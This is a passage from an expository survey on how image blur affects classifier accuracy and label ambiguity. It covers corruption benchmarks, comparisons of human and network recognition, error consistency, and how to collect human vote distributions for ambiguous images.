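| MNIST | 28 | 1 | 3.6% | 97% | about 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 1 | 3.1% | 87% | 31% |
| ImageNet (top-5) | 384 | 4 | 1.0% | 91% | 62% |
| ImageNet (top-5) | 384 | 8 | 2.1% | 91% | 17% |

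The blur on MNIST was the heaviest relative to image size but reduced accuracy the least. The CIFAR-10 test at σ = 1 was equivalent to σ = 12 on a 384-pixel photograph, which is heavier than either ImageNet test. The networks, class counts and accuracy measures all differ, so the table can't be used to rank the datasets by ambiguity. It does show that, even after adjusting for image size, a σ that is mild for one dataset can be severe for another.

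### The corruption benchmarks

ImageNet-C is a fixed set of distorted images, so results from different laboratories can be compared. Its 15 main distortions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Each distortion has five severity levels, making 75 test conditions. The blur group contains defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.

The headline ImageNet-C score is based on 15 main distortions, which do not include Gaussian blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich added one extra distortion to each group for further experiments, and Gaussian blur is the extra one in the blur group. The nearest equivalent among the main 15 is defocus blur.

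A severity level is only a rank within one type of distortion. The released code sets the σ for each Gaussian-blur level. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made editions for other image sizes, including CIFAR-10-C for 32-pixel images. Level 3 may have a different σ in each edition, so anyone reporting a Gaussian-blur result should look up the σ and report it with the image size.

File storage also affects the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs. Like rounding, compression can erase faint detail that the blur has only weakened.

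#### Mean corruption error

Some distortions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every classifier with AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a classifier gets wrong at severity s of distortion c. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

usually written as a percentage. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 main distortions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

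In a 2019 comparison of seven networks, ResNet-50 did best, with a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7. Its corruption errors were 75 for defocus blur, 78 for motion blur, 80 for zoom blur and 89 for glass blur. A score of 75 means that it made three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, so converting the score to an accuracy requires AlexNet's error rates.

Suppose AlexNet's error rates on some blur are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at the five levels, and a newer network's are 30%, 40%, 55%, 75% and 90%. The newer network's corruption error is the ratio of the sums, 290/350, or 83%. If level 5 is so blurred that no classifier could get more than 10% right, we learn nothing about either network from that level. Leaving it out lowers the score to 200/260, or 77%. Images that nobody can classify pull every score towards 100% and make good and bad classifiers look more alike.

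The benchmark also has a relative corruption error, which subtracts each classifier's error on clean images before taking the ratio. If the clean error rates in this example are 24% for the newer network and 44% for AlexNet, the increases over clean error at the five levels total 170 and 130 percentage points. The newer network's relative score is then 131, worse than AlexNet's, although it makes fewer errors at every level except the last, where they tie. Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in real networks, where mCE improved from AlexNet to ResNet but relative mCE suggested that robustness itself had declined slightly.

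Like plain accuracy, neither score takes account of the classifier's probabilities.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which tests whether a classifier's predictions stay the same as an image changes slightly. It includes sequences of more than 30 frames with motion blur and zoom blur. The flip probability is the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the top class changes. Calculating it requires no correct label, so it doesn't matter whether the original label still applies. But a classifier that correctly gives 0.51 to cat and 0.49 to dog may switch between them after a tiny change, so a flip on an ambiguous image isn't necessarily a fault. The measure makes most sense when the changes are small and the subject remains clear.

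#### MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer started with 31 distortions of MNIST and kept 15. They wanted distortions that could occur in practice, differed from one another, lowered the accuracy of existing networks and left the digit readable. Each has one strength level instead of five. The only blurs among the 15 are glass blur and motion blur. They left the other 16, including Gaussian, defocus and zoom blur, out of the main benchmark but released the code for them.

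The network trained on sharp images averaged 91.21% accuracy over the 15 distortions, with an error rate about eleven times as high as on clean digits. That average includes shifts, stripes and edge drawings as well as the two blurs, so it is not a measure of robustness to blur.

Both benchmarks restrict the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C images and discourage training on the same distortions. Mu and Gilmer argue that a benchmark for unexpected distortions loses its meaning once a network has trained on them. These restrictions make sense for measuring how well a classifier handles unfamiliar distortions, but they are a drawback for measuring ambiguity, because a low score may mean either that the images were unfamiliar or that they no longer show their class.

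### Whether the original label still applies

All these accuracy figures use the sharp photograph's label as the correct answer for the blurred one. Some researchers state this assumption openly, such as Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), who write in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that Gaussian-blurred CIFAR images "maintain the same ground-truth labels". The label still describes the object that was photographed, but the blurred image may not show enough detail to identify it.

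Kotelevskii and Panov trained ensembles of 20 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could separate blurred images from sharp ones. A randomly chosen blurred image had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen sharp one about 84% to 88% of the time, depending on the measure of uncertainty. If every blurred image still shows its class clearly, all the extra uncertainty comes from unfamiliarity. But if the blur has made some images ambiguous, part of the extra uncertainty is correct and would remain after any amount of training.

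The 2026 benchmark with the "cat" attractor is inconsistent about whether a corruption must preserve what an image shows. It defines a corruption as a change that degrades an image while preserving its semantic content (what the image shows). But in one of its examples, the contrast of a dog photograph is reduced until the fur, snout and ears disappear and the silhouette looks more like a black cat. The paper describes the most plausible label as having changed. This example involves contrast rather than blur, but blur removes the same features.

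In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use accuracy on sharp images as the target for repairing a network's response to distorted images. In one experiment, they trained a small classifier on the output of SigLIP, a network that converts each image into a list of numbers. They used 500 pairs of clean and distorted ImageNet photographs to estimate the direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to the distortion. They then removed the component along that direction from each distorted image's list and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back.

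For glass blur, most of their methods could tell distorted images from clean ones almost perfectly, but removing the component recovered little of the lost accuracy. The best method recovered about 19%, most of the others recovered between 3% and 13%, and one reduced accuracy further. Full recovery would be possible only if the blurred images still contained enough detail to identify their classes. The experiment cannot show how much of the remaining loss is due to missing detail, because removing a single component may be too crude to correct the rest.

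## Finding out what people can still recognise

When a classifier gets a blurred photograph wrong, showing the photograph to people helps establish whether its class was still visible. If people name 95% of a set of blurred images correctly, missing detail can't explain why a classifier gets half of them wrong. How much blur people can tolerate depends heavily on how the test is designed.

### Designing the test

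Most people don't know the names of a hundred dog breeds, so they can't choose among ImageNet's thousand classes. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) groups part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) instead uses ten dog breeds, chosen to be hard to tell apart. People therefore tolerate less blur when naming the breed than they would if they only had to recognise a dog. Random guessing would score 6.25% with 16 classes and 10% with ten. Participants in both experiments had to pick a class even when they were unsure, as an ordinary classifier does.

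A network trained on the thousand original classes needs a rule for choosing among the 16 everyday ones. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of the original classes within each everyday class. A follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), averaged them. The difference matters most when a network's probability is spread over many classes. The 16 everyday classes cover 227 of the original ones, including more than a hundred dog breeds. If a network spread its probability evenly over all 227, adding would give "dog" and averaging would give a tie between all 16 classes.

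Practice removes errors unrelated to vision, such as those caused by hunting for the right button. In 2021 each participant did 320 practice trials on undistorted images and heard a beep after every wrong answer, but got no such feedback during the test. Practice on sharp images teaches people the task without teaching them to recognise blurred images. Practice on blurred images, with feedback, would probably raise the threshold, and it would make participants more comparable to a blur-trained classifier (one whose training images include blurred ones) than to a sharp-trained one.

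In both experiments, Geirhos and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds and then replaced it with random noise. This leaves no time for a second look, and the noise limits further processing in the brain. This makes for a fairer comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. But an experimenter who wants to know whether an image still shows its class should let people look for as long as they like. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with more time.

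Someone who sees a photograph sharp and then blurred might recognise the blurred version from memory, so it is safest to show each person each photograph at only one blur level (σ). If the experimenter rotates the levels among participants, every photograph still appears at every level.

Dodge and Karam used a different method that needs fewer trials. They showed the most distorted version of each photograph first and a milder one later only if the person had got it wrong. Anyone who recognised a heavily blurred version received credit for all the milder ones. This gives a threshold for each photograph, but it inflates accuracy, because a lucky guess at the heaviest blur counts at all five levels. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would score 10% at the heaviest level and 41% at the lightest (1 − 0.9⁵). An attentive participant could score higher still by ruling out their earlier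 answers, since a photograph reappears only after a wrong answer.

The 2018 blur test used greyscale images. Broad patches of colour survive heavy blur, so people would probably have recognised colour versions of the same photographs at a larger σ.

Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but the experimenter can't control their screens, viewing distance or attention, so Geirhos and colleagues preferred a few participants who each did many trials in a dark room. In 2021 they also tested everyone's eyesight beforehand. Dodge and Karam recruited 15 crowd workers, checked them on sharp photographs, and removed one who scored 8%, no better than guessing. Their answers would have made every blur level look harder than it was.

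### From answers to a threshold

A common way to summarise the answers is to fit an S-shaped curve of accuracy against blur width, such as

A(σ) = g + (1 − g − m) / (1 + (σ/σ₅₀)ᵇ)

Here g is the accuracy of guessing, m is the share of sharp images people get wrong, and b sets how steeply accuracy falls as blur increases. The threshold σ₅₀ is the blur width at which accuracy is halfway between g and its level on sharp images. Fitting software searches for the values of σ₅₀, b and m that make the observed answers most probable.

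The mistakes in m include slips and missed responses. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues gave participants 1.5 seconds to click on a class and counted a failure to click as an error. Participants failed to click in 1.9% of trials on average. Leaving m out of the curve would mean attributing some of these errors to blur.

Suppose a test with 16 classes gives m = 0.02, b = 4 and σ₅₀ = 8 pixels on images 224 pixels wide. The fitted accuracy is 96% at σ = 3, 64% at σ = 7, 33% at σ = 10 and 13% at σ = 15. The halfway accuracy is 52%, which puts the threshold at 8 pixels. A criterion of 90% accuracy would put it at 4.4 pixels on the same curve. In a test with two classes, the halfway accuracy would be 74%, because guessing gives 50%. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the criterion and the number of classes.

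A single curve for all images hides the differences between them. If half the photographs become unrecognisable near σ = 4 and the rest near σ = 12, average accuracy at σ = 8 is about 50%, yet hardly any photograph is borderline at that blur level. A classifier should be confident about half of these images and unsure about the other half. Testing this requires answers from several people for each image at each blur level.

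### Blur and noise in people and networks

Dodge and Karam's participants had unlimited time and could look at example photographs of each breed while they answered. The test photographs had either Gaussian blur, with σ from 2 to 10 pixels, or random noise. The paper doesn't state the image size, so σ can't be expressed as a fraction of image width.

People averaged 92.9% accuracy on sharp photographs, about the same as the three networks. People did much better than the networks on blurred and noisy photographs, even when the networks had further training on the same type of distortion. People's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, and the reverse was true of the networks.

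Neither trend means much alone, because blur levels and noise levels can't be matched on a common scale. The reversal between people and networks is more informative, since both were tested on the same images. People plausibly handled noise better than blur because they could still see a dog's outline through the speckle, whereas blur removed the detail that distinguishes one breed from another. Noise was apparently less familiar to the networks than blur.

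The extra training used only 25 photographs per breed, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well a network trained thoroughly on blurred images could do.

People might have outperformed networks because they looked at the images for longer. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by showing each image for 100 milliseconds, too short for eye movements. Eight people in a laboratory sorted photographs into eight easy classes, including flamingo, elephant and crocodile. They averaged 99.3% accuracy on sharp images.

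On blurred images, people again did far better than networks trained on sharp images. Networks trained on blurred images did almost as well as people at most blur levels but fell behind at the heaviest. Long viewing therefore does not fully explain people's advantage. However, no noise patch followed the image, so the brain could continue to process it after it disappeared. Dodge and Karam also note that colour alone may be enough to recognise some of these animals, which would have helped the networks.

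### Accuracy and entropy with everyday classes

In the 2018 blur test by Geirhos and colleagues, six people each completed 1,280 trials with images 224 pixels wide. The paper reports eight blur levels but lists seven values of σ: 0, 1, 3, 7, 10, 15 and 40 pixels. The three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, were trained on sharp images. They had an advantage because the test photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so they had already trained on the sharp versions.

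People were nevertheless clearly more accurate on the blurred images. In the 2021 follow-up, four people saw images from the same test, and their average accuracy was below 20% at σ = 15 and σ = 40, but not at σ = 10. So a blur of about 7% of the image width made most of the photographs unrecognisable when people saw them for 200 milliseconds and without colour.

Geirhos and colleagues also measured response entropy, which shows how evenly an observer spreads their answers over the classes. There were 16 classes, each shown equally often, and an observer who used all the answers equally would have a response entropy of 4 bits. One who answered "dog" half the time and divided the rest evenly would have 2.95 bits. People stayed near 4 bits as the images got worse, while all three networks increasingly favoured a few classes.

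Response entropy differs from predictive entropy, which describes the probabilities for a single image. A network that gave each of the 16 categories as its answer equally often, with complete certainty each time, would have a response entropy of 4 bits and a predictive entropy of zero. A low response entropy is not always a fault, for the same reason that frequent "cat" answers on blurred CIFAR-10 images need not be. Adding up the probabilities of more than a hundred breeds may also have pushed some answers towards "dog", but the networks' preferences changed from one distortion to another, and the number of original classes did not fully explain them.

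The networks' predictive entropy, calculated over all thousand classes and averaged over images, generally rose as the distortion got stronger, as it should. But with blur, ResNet-152 became more certain again at the stronger levels. It concentrated its probability on a few classes even though people were close to guessing at these levels and it was less accurate than they were. ResNet-152 was also consistently more confident than the other two networks.

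### Whether people and models miss the same images

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 newer models with people on 17 sets of altered images, using 85,120 trials from 90 participants. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. Blur was one of five sets on which people remained more robust, along with sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. These models are now at least five years old, so the gap for blur may have closed since.

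A person and a model can each get 70 of 100 images right but fail on different ones. In 2018 the participants saw different photographs, which ruled out comparing their answers image by image, so in 2021 everyone in a given test saw the same ones.

Error consistency measures the overlap. Let o be the share of images on which two observers are either both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

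e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and the error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Error consistency is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two observers each classify 70 of 100 images correctly, the agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.58, and by chance they would share 9 of the 30 errors each makes. Error consistency is 0.29 if they share 15 errors, 0.38 if they share 17 and 0.43 if they share 18.

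A version of CLIP had the highest average error consistency with people over all 17 sets, at 0.28, compared with 0.43 between people. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, got 83% of the images right, compared with 72% for people. Its error consistency with people was only 0.17, so its errors were evidently on rather different images from theirs.

On blur and the four other image sets where people outperformed the models, more accurate models also made more human-like errors. Error consistency, which measures this similarity, does not automatically rise with accuracy. If a model's additional correct answers were spread randomly across the images, its error consistency would still be about zero. So as these models improved, they tended to learn to recognise the same images that people could.

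On many sets, people agreed more in their errors at moderate distortion than at slight or severe distortion. This would happen if some images were more ambiguous than others. At slight distortion most errors are slips, at moderate distortion some images are hard for everyone, and at severe distortion everyone guesses. Geirhos and colleagues excluded levels where average human accuracy was below 20%, because comparing errors there would mean comparing guesses.

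Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right. If a person labels a blurred dog a cat and a model labels it a truck, the two count as agreeing. The measure also leaves out confidence, so a model could match people's errors perfectly while assigning full confidence to every wrong answer.

### Blurring a model's input to match human errors

Imagen, a model built to generate images, later set a record error consistency of 0.31 when researchers used it as a classifier. One proposed explanation was that learning to generate images makes a model see more as people do. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points to a simpler explanation, that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail much as blur does.

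To test this explanation, they changed only the input to a large open version of CLIP, without retraining it. The scores are averages over the same 17 sets of images.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original input | 0.28 | 78% |
| CLIP, input reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| CLIP, input blurred at σ = 2.5 (224-pixel image) | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

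Blurring the input images at σ = 2.5 halved the gap between Imagen's consistency with people and people's consistency with one another. Most of the other models tested also became more consistent with people as blur increased, up to a point, and then less consistent with further blur. The participants had seen the images without this extra blur.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the result to the limits of human vision. The eye's optics and early visual processing reduce the contrast of fine patterns, especially when an image appears only briefly. Earlier experiments had measured how sensitivity to contrast depends on how fine a pattern is and how fast it changes. For a 200-millisecond display, the Gaussian blur that best matched these measurements also had a σ of about 2.5 pixels. This blur leaves 29% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every ten pixels and almost none in stripes that repeat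 every four. When Wolff and colleagues filtered the images with the measured sensitivity curve instead, error consistency was 0.365, practically the same as with the Gaussian blur.

The match between the two widths is good evidence for this account but doesn't prove it. Any filter that removes fine texture would take away cues that a model uses and people mostly don't, whether or not the filter resembles the eye.

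Part of the gain may also come from how error consistency is calculated. A model needs roughly human accuracy to score high, and one that got every image right would score zero. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest average anyone could reach is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Blurring reduced CLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average, which alone left more room for agreement. But the drop in accuracy can't explain the whole gain, because extra errors on random images would not have matched people's errors.

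The finding has limited relevance to images that are already blurred. Blur widths combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so adding a blur of 2.5 pixels raises σ from 10 to only 10.3, but from 1 to 2.7. Any improvement on the blurred set should therefore come mainly from its mildest levels. Wolff and colleagues also tested only short viewing times. With longer viewing, people see finer detail and move their eyes, so the best filter would probably be different.

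### Requiring reliability only where people are reliable

Human thresholds can also determine which images a classifier should get right. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change to an image should not affect a vision system's answers if it does not affect people's. The paper defines two requirements for changes within the range that people tolerate. Accuracy on the changed images must be at least as high as on the originals, and the system's answers must stay the same as often as they do after barely noticeable changes. Once the human range is known, the second requirement can be tested without correct labels.

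To find this range, Hu and colleagues asked about 2,000 crowd workers whether photographs contained a car. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, five people judged it, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The test covered eight types of change, including defocus blur but not Gaussian blur. Because the same setting can harm one photograph far more than another, they measured the strength of each change with a score from 0 to 1 for lost image quality. They sorted the images by this score, smoothed the human results and used a statistical test to find where accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals.

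For defocus blur, the limit was 0.98, close to the maximum, so people can apparently tell whether a photograph contains a car after almost any amount of blur in the tested range. The defocus images in ImageNet-C were not blurred as heavily. However, the car result doesn't show that people could name the right one of a thousand classes in the same images.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For defocus blur, the shortfalls were tiny. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 99.6% on the originals to 99.2% on the blurred images. Networks might fall further short of the same requirement on a harder task.

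Setting the blur limit by statistical significance makes it depend on the number of answers. If people are 95% accurate on the originals, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level can detect a drop of about 4 percentage points with 100 answers per blur level, and about 0.4 points with 10,000. A larger experiment would therefore tend to give a lower limit, even if people's eyesight was the same. It would be better to choose the acceptable drop in advance, perhaps 2 points, and read the corresponding σ off a fitted curve.

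The requirements also don't cover images too blurred for people to recognise. A system could meet them and still be certain of its answer for every such image. To test uncertainty, one would have to add a requirement on the system's confidence for these images.

Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez (2020), in *Laconic Image Classification*, reduce each photograph's resolution or colours, or crop it, until any further reduction would make an observer's answer wrong. The result is a minimal image for that observer, which may be a person or a network. To compare the different kinds of reduction, they measure the information left in the image by the entropy of the image data, not of a classifier's predictions.

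They then exchanged the minimal images, and people did better on those made for networks than networks did on those made for people. An experimenter could find the equivalent limit for blur by raising σ until the observer fails. The images just before that limit would be useful for testing uncertainty, because many of them should be close to ambiguous. A single correct answer could be a lucky guess, so the experimenter should check each limit with several people.

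### Whether human performance is the limit

One objection to all these methods is that an image people can't recognise may still contain enough information to identify its class. The 2018 experiment supports this objection. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on a single type of distortion, blur included, the networks beat people on that distortion by a large margin. The images evidently contained information that people had not used in 200 milliseconds.

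A network receives finer differences in brightness than a person can see on a screen. It can also train on far more blurred images than any participant sees, and learn patterns in the collection from them, such as which backgrounds usually appear with boats. These patterns may not hold for photographs from elsewhere.

In Dodge and Karam's experiments, by contrast, people beat the networks trained on blurred images. But those networks had only 200 to 250 photographs for the extra training, so their error rates were probably also far above the Bayes error. The lowest error rate that any person or network has reached on the same images is the tightest upper bound that such tests can put on the Bayes error.

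People's failure to recognise a blurred image is weak evidence that the image is ambiguous, and it does not by itself show that a confident classifier is overconfident. Suppose people identify 30% of a set of heavily blurred images correctly, and a classifier's average confidence on the same images is 90%. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, it is using information that people missed. If it is right 35% of the time, it is overconfident by 55 percentage points, regardless of the Bayes error.

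## Obtaining label distributions for ambiguous images

Comparing a classifier's accuracy with its average confidence shows whether it is overconfident overall, but not whether it is unsure about the right images. Checking that requires a reference for each image, ideally its label distribution, which nobody can calculate for photographs. One approach is to ask many people to name the class and use their votes, assuming that people disagree about an image to the extent that it is ambiguous. Another is to generate deliberately ambiguous images, assuming that the program generating them labels each one correctly. The easiest is to blur ordinary photographs and soften their labels by a rule, but writing the rule requires knowing how quickly blur hides the class.

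### Votes on ordinary images

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 votes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each image has between 47 and 63 votes, with an average of 51. Participants clicked one of ten labels arranged around the image, in an order that changed from person to person. They had no time limit but were asked to be both quick and accurate. After some practice, each person classified 200 images. An obvious image appeared after every 20 trials, and the researchers removed the 14 of 2,571 participants who got fewer than 75% of these right.

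The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its 32-pixel images are hard enough to cause disagreement. On large photographs of clearly different classes, people make so few errors that a small number of votes reveals almost nothing. Even in CIFAR-10H, most images are clear. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues report in *Is one annotation enough?* that 95.44% of the votes agree with the majority for their image. But they also show an image that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat and only 4% of people voted "cat", alongside other cat images on which everyone did.

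The share of people who vote for a class can differ from the probability of that class. Suppose a blurred image has a 0.7 probability of being a cat and a 0.3 probability of being a dog, and 50 people all estimate these probabilities correctly. If they each want to be right as often as possible, all 50 will answer "cat", and the image will look unambiguous. The vote shares match the probabilities only if people's impressions of the image vary enough for 30% of them to answer "dog".

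In a blur test, the class of the original photograph is known, so the experimenter can check whether the vote shares match how ambiguous the images are. Among the blurred images that 70% of people labelled "cat", about 70% should come from photographs of cats. If 90% do, the votes exaggerate the ambiguity. The check needs many votes per image, because a 70% share of only a few votes may be mostly chance.

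*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-ReaL, a set of new labels for ImageNet's validation photographs, based on people's judgements. The labels list the acceptable classes for each photograph but don't give a probability for each class. Researchers can use them to check whether a classifier's answer was reasonable, but not how confident it should have been.

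Sanders, Kriz and colleagues, in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, asked people for probabilities directly. Their dataset, SQUID-E, contains 12,000 frames from online videos of 20 types of event, such as weddings, parades and protests. The event is often unclear from a single frame, even if it is obvious from the whole video. For 1,800 of the frames, six people each used a slider from 0% to 100% to show how likely it was that the frame came from a video of a given event. This method records people's uncertainty even when they all agree on the most likely class, because each person can give a probability such as 70%.

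The probability people give also depends on how common they think each event is. While selecting participants, Sanders and colleagues treated any rating above 5% for a completely black frame as a mistake. This limit is right if all 20 events are equally common. But in one version of the task, half of the frames shown came from the named event, so someone who knew this should have rated a black frame at 50%. Anyone collecting probabilities for heavily blurred images should tell participants how common each class is.

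### Votes at several levels of distortion

CIFAR-10H votes describe the original CIFAR-10 test images, so they can be wrong for blurred copies. Suppose all 51 voters recognised a cat in the original, but the blurred version looks equally like a cat and a dog. New votes would split about 26 to 25, while the old votes would remain 51 to 0. A classifier that correctly gave even odds would look badly underconfident against the old votes. There is no standard correction for this, because blur affects some images far more than others. Nearly all voters may still recognise a ship on open water at a σ that makes cats and dogs indistinguishable.

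ImageNet-16H has separate votes for each level of distortion. It contains 1,200 ImageNet photographs, split equally among 16 everyday classes. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) lists four strengths of distortion. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports 7,247 answers at the weakest level and 7,239 at the strongest, or about six per image at each level. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high.

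A blur dataset needs this design, but ImageNet-16H uses phase noise instead of blur. Phase noise shifts each of the striped patterns that make up an image by a random amount, in this dataset by up to 80, 95, 110 or 125 degrees, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. The stripes keep their contrast, whereas blur reduces it and leaves the stripes in place. An image that is ambiguous under phase noise may therefore be clear under blur, so the votes can't be used as labels for blurred images.

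Yáñez and colleagues compared people with five networks that had trained briefly on the noisy images. People were more accurate at the weakest noise level, but most of the networks were more accurate at the strongest. In the 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on a distortion were also more accurate than people. People's votes on very noisy images can therefore exaggerate how ambiguous the images are, and the same could be true for heavily blurred images.

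Yáñez and colleagues say the photographs came from ImageNet's training set, but Kerrigan and colleagues say they came from its test set. If they are training photographs, most ImageNet classifiers will have been trained on the sharp versions, so anyone using the dataset should check the source first.

Confidence ratings could make a small number of votes more informative. Someone torn between cat and dog has to choose one, and a rating of "low" records the doubt but not the other class. The evidence that these ratings help is weak so far. When Yáñez and colleagues combined people's answers with those of networks, ignoring the confidence ratings made no measurable difference to accuracy. Kerrigan and colleagues note that people find it hard to rate their own confidence accurately and that doing so takes time. It may be better to spend the same money on collecting more votes.

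A version of ImageNet-16H with blurred images would be fairly cheap to make. If 250 people each classified the same 200 photographs, with five values of σ rotated evenly among the participants, every photograph would get 50 votes at every σ, for a total of 50,000 answers. Participants in CIFAR-10H received $1.50 for classifying 200 images, which took about 15 minutes. At that rate, pay would total $375, or perhaps $1,000 at a more reasonable wage.

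Geirhos and colleagues, in their 2021 blur test, and Hu and colleagues, in their car study, collected only four or five answers per image.

### How many votes an image needs

Suppose that, if everyone in a large population saw an image, 70% would call it a cat and 30% a dog. The probability that six random people all give the same answer is

0.7⁶ + 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.118

so about 12% of such images would look completely unambiguous. The six would split evenly on another 19%, and on 7% most of them would say "dog".

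If 70% of annotators would vote "cat" for an image, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), where n is the number of votes. It is 19 percentage points with six votes, 6.4 with 51 and 5 with 84. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that their six ratings per frame are too few to capture the distribution of human judgements.

Random errors in the vote shares tend to cancel out in an average over many images. Errors in entropy don't, because a small sample makes an image look less ambiguous than it is. If class k has true probability pₖ, its share of n votes varies from sample to sample with variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n. The class contributes −pₖ ln pₖ to the entropy, and the graph of this function bends downwards, with second derivative −1/pₖ. Random variation in the share therefore lowers the average contribution by roughly half the variance times 1/pₖ:

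½ · pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n · 1/pₖ = (1 − pₖ)/(2n)

Adding this up over K classes gives a total shortfall of about

(K − 1)/(2n)

because the probabilities add up to one. The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. K counts only the classes that are plausible for the image.

The table compares the true entropy with the exact average entropy that one would calculate from 6 or 51 votes.

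| True label distribution | True entropy | Average from 6 votes | Average from 51 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.74 bits | 0.87 bits |
| 16 equally likely classes | 4.00 bits | 2.29 bits | 3.77 bits |

For six votes, the approximate formula gives 0.76 and 2.20 bits, which is close in both cases. With 16 equally likely classes, the true entropy is 4 bits, which six votes cannot reach because even six different answers have an entropy of only 2.58 bits.

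The shortfall is largest for heavily blurred images, because they leave the most classes plausible. A classifier with perfectly correct probabilities would seem too uncertain compared with six votes per image, and the apparent error would grow with σ. Adding (K − 1)/(2n), where K is the number of classes that received votes, removes part of the shortfall. It doesn't change the estimate for images on which everyone happened to agree, because K is then 1.

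It is safer to collect the same number of votes for every image, even if this means using fewer images, than to collect three votes per image and ask for more only when they differ. The second method might save money, but if 70% of people would give an image one label and 30% would give it another, three voters would agree 37% of the time, and the image would be recorded as unambiguous.

### Disagreement that doesn't come from the image

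Some voters click at random, which can make images seem much more ambiguous than they are. Suppose 5% of answers in a test with 16 classes are random clicks and the rest are correct. Even with unlimited votes, a clear image would have an entropy of 0.46 bits, more than half that of an image with a 70/30 split between two classes.

The way researchers collect labels can greatly affect how many are wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes CIFAR-10N, which has three labels for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The researchers paid people 3 cents for every ten images, with a bonus for those who did more than the average amount of work, and rejected only those whose answers followed a fixed pattern. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. CIFAR-10H used practice and attention checks, and Kerrigan and colleagues found that a randomly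 chosen vote was wrong for 4.62% of its images. The two datasets label different images from CIFAR-10, so most of the difference in error rates probably comes from how the labels were collected.

The pattern of errors in CIFAR-10N also suggests carelessness. If mistakes had nothing to do with the image, all three labels would be right for about 56% of images (0.82³, allowing for rounding). If people made mistakes only on the same difficult images, the figure could be as high as 82%. The actual figure was 60%, so mistakes were spread almost randomly over the images. An experimenter who treated these votes as label distributions would therefore mistake thousands of clear images for ambiguous ones.

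Careful annotators can still disagree about what the classes mean. In CIFAR-10N, people often confused trucks with automobiles, and they chose "automobile" more often than "truck". Some of them may have recognised the vehicle and disagreed only about what to call it.

The rules for counting answers can also change the measured agreement. Schmarje and colleagues made two datasets from one collection of plant photographs that volunteers had tagged. When they used only answers with exactly one tag from a list of six, an average of 88.6% of answers agreed with the majority. When they also included answers with several tags, agreement fell to 66.5%. The two versions contain roughly the same number of photographs, so the photographs themselves probably do not account for much of the drop.

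People also disagree because some lack relevant knowledge. Sanders and colleagues give the example of a frame from the wedding of Princess Ayako of Japan, which was easier to identify for people who had seen the news or knew Japanese wedding customs. They also suggest that people look at different parts of an image and differ in how they express doubt as a number.

Sanders and colleagues asked five people to rate 60 frames each again five months later. The correlation between a person's old and new ratings averaged 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different people. Much of the disagreement between people was evidently due to individuals' own inconsistency, which would remain even if everyone had the same knowledge and habits.

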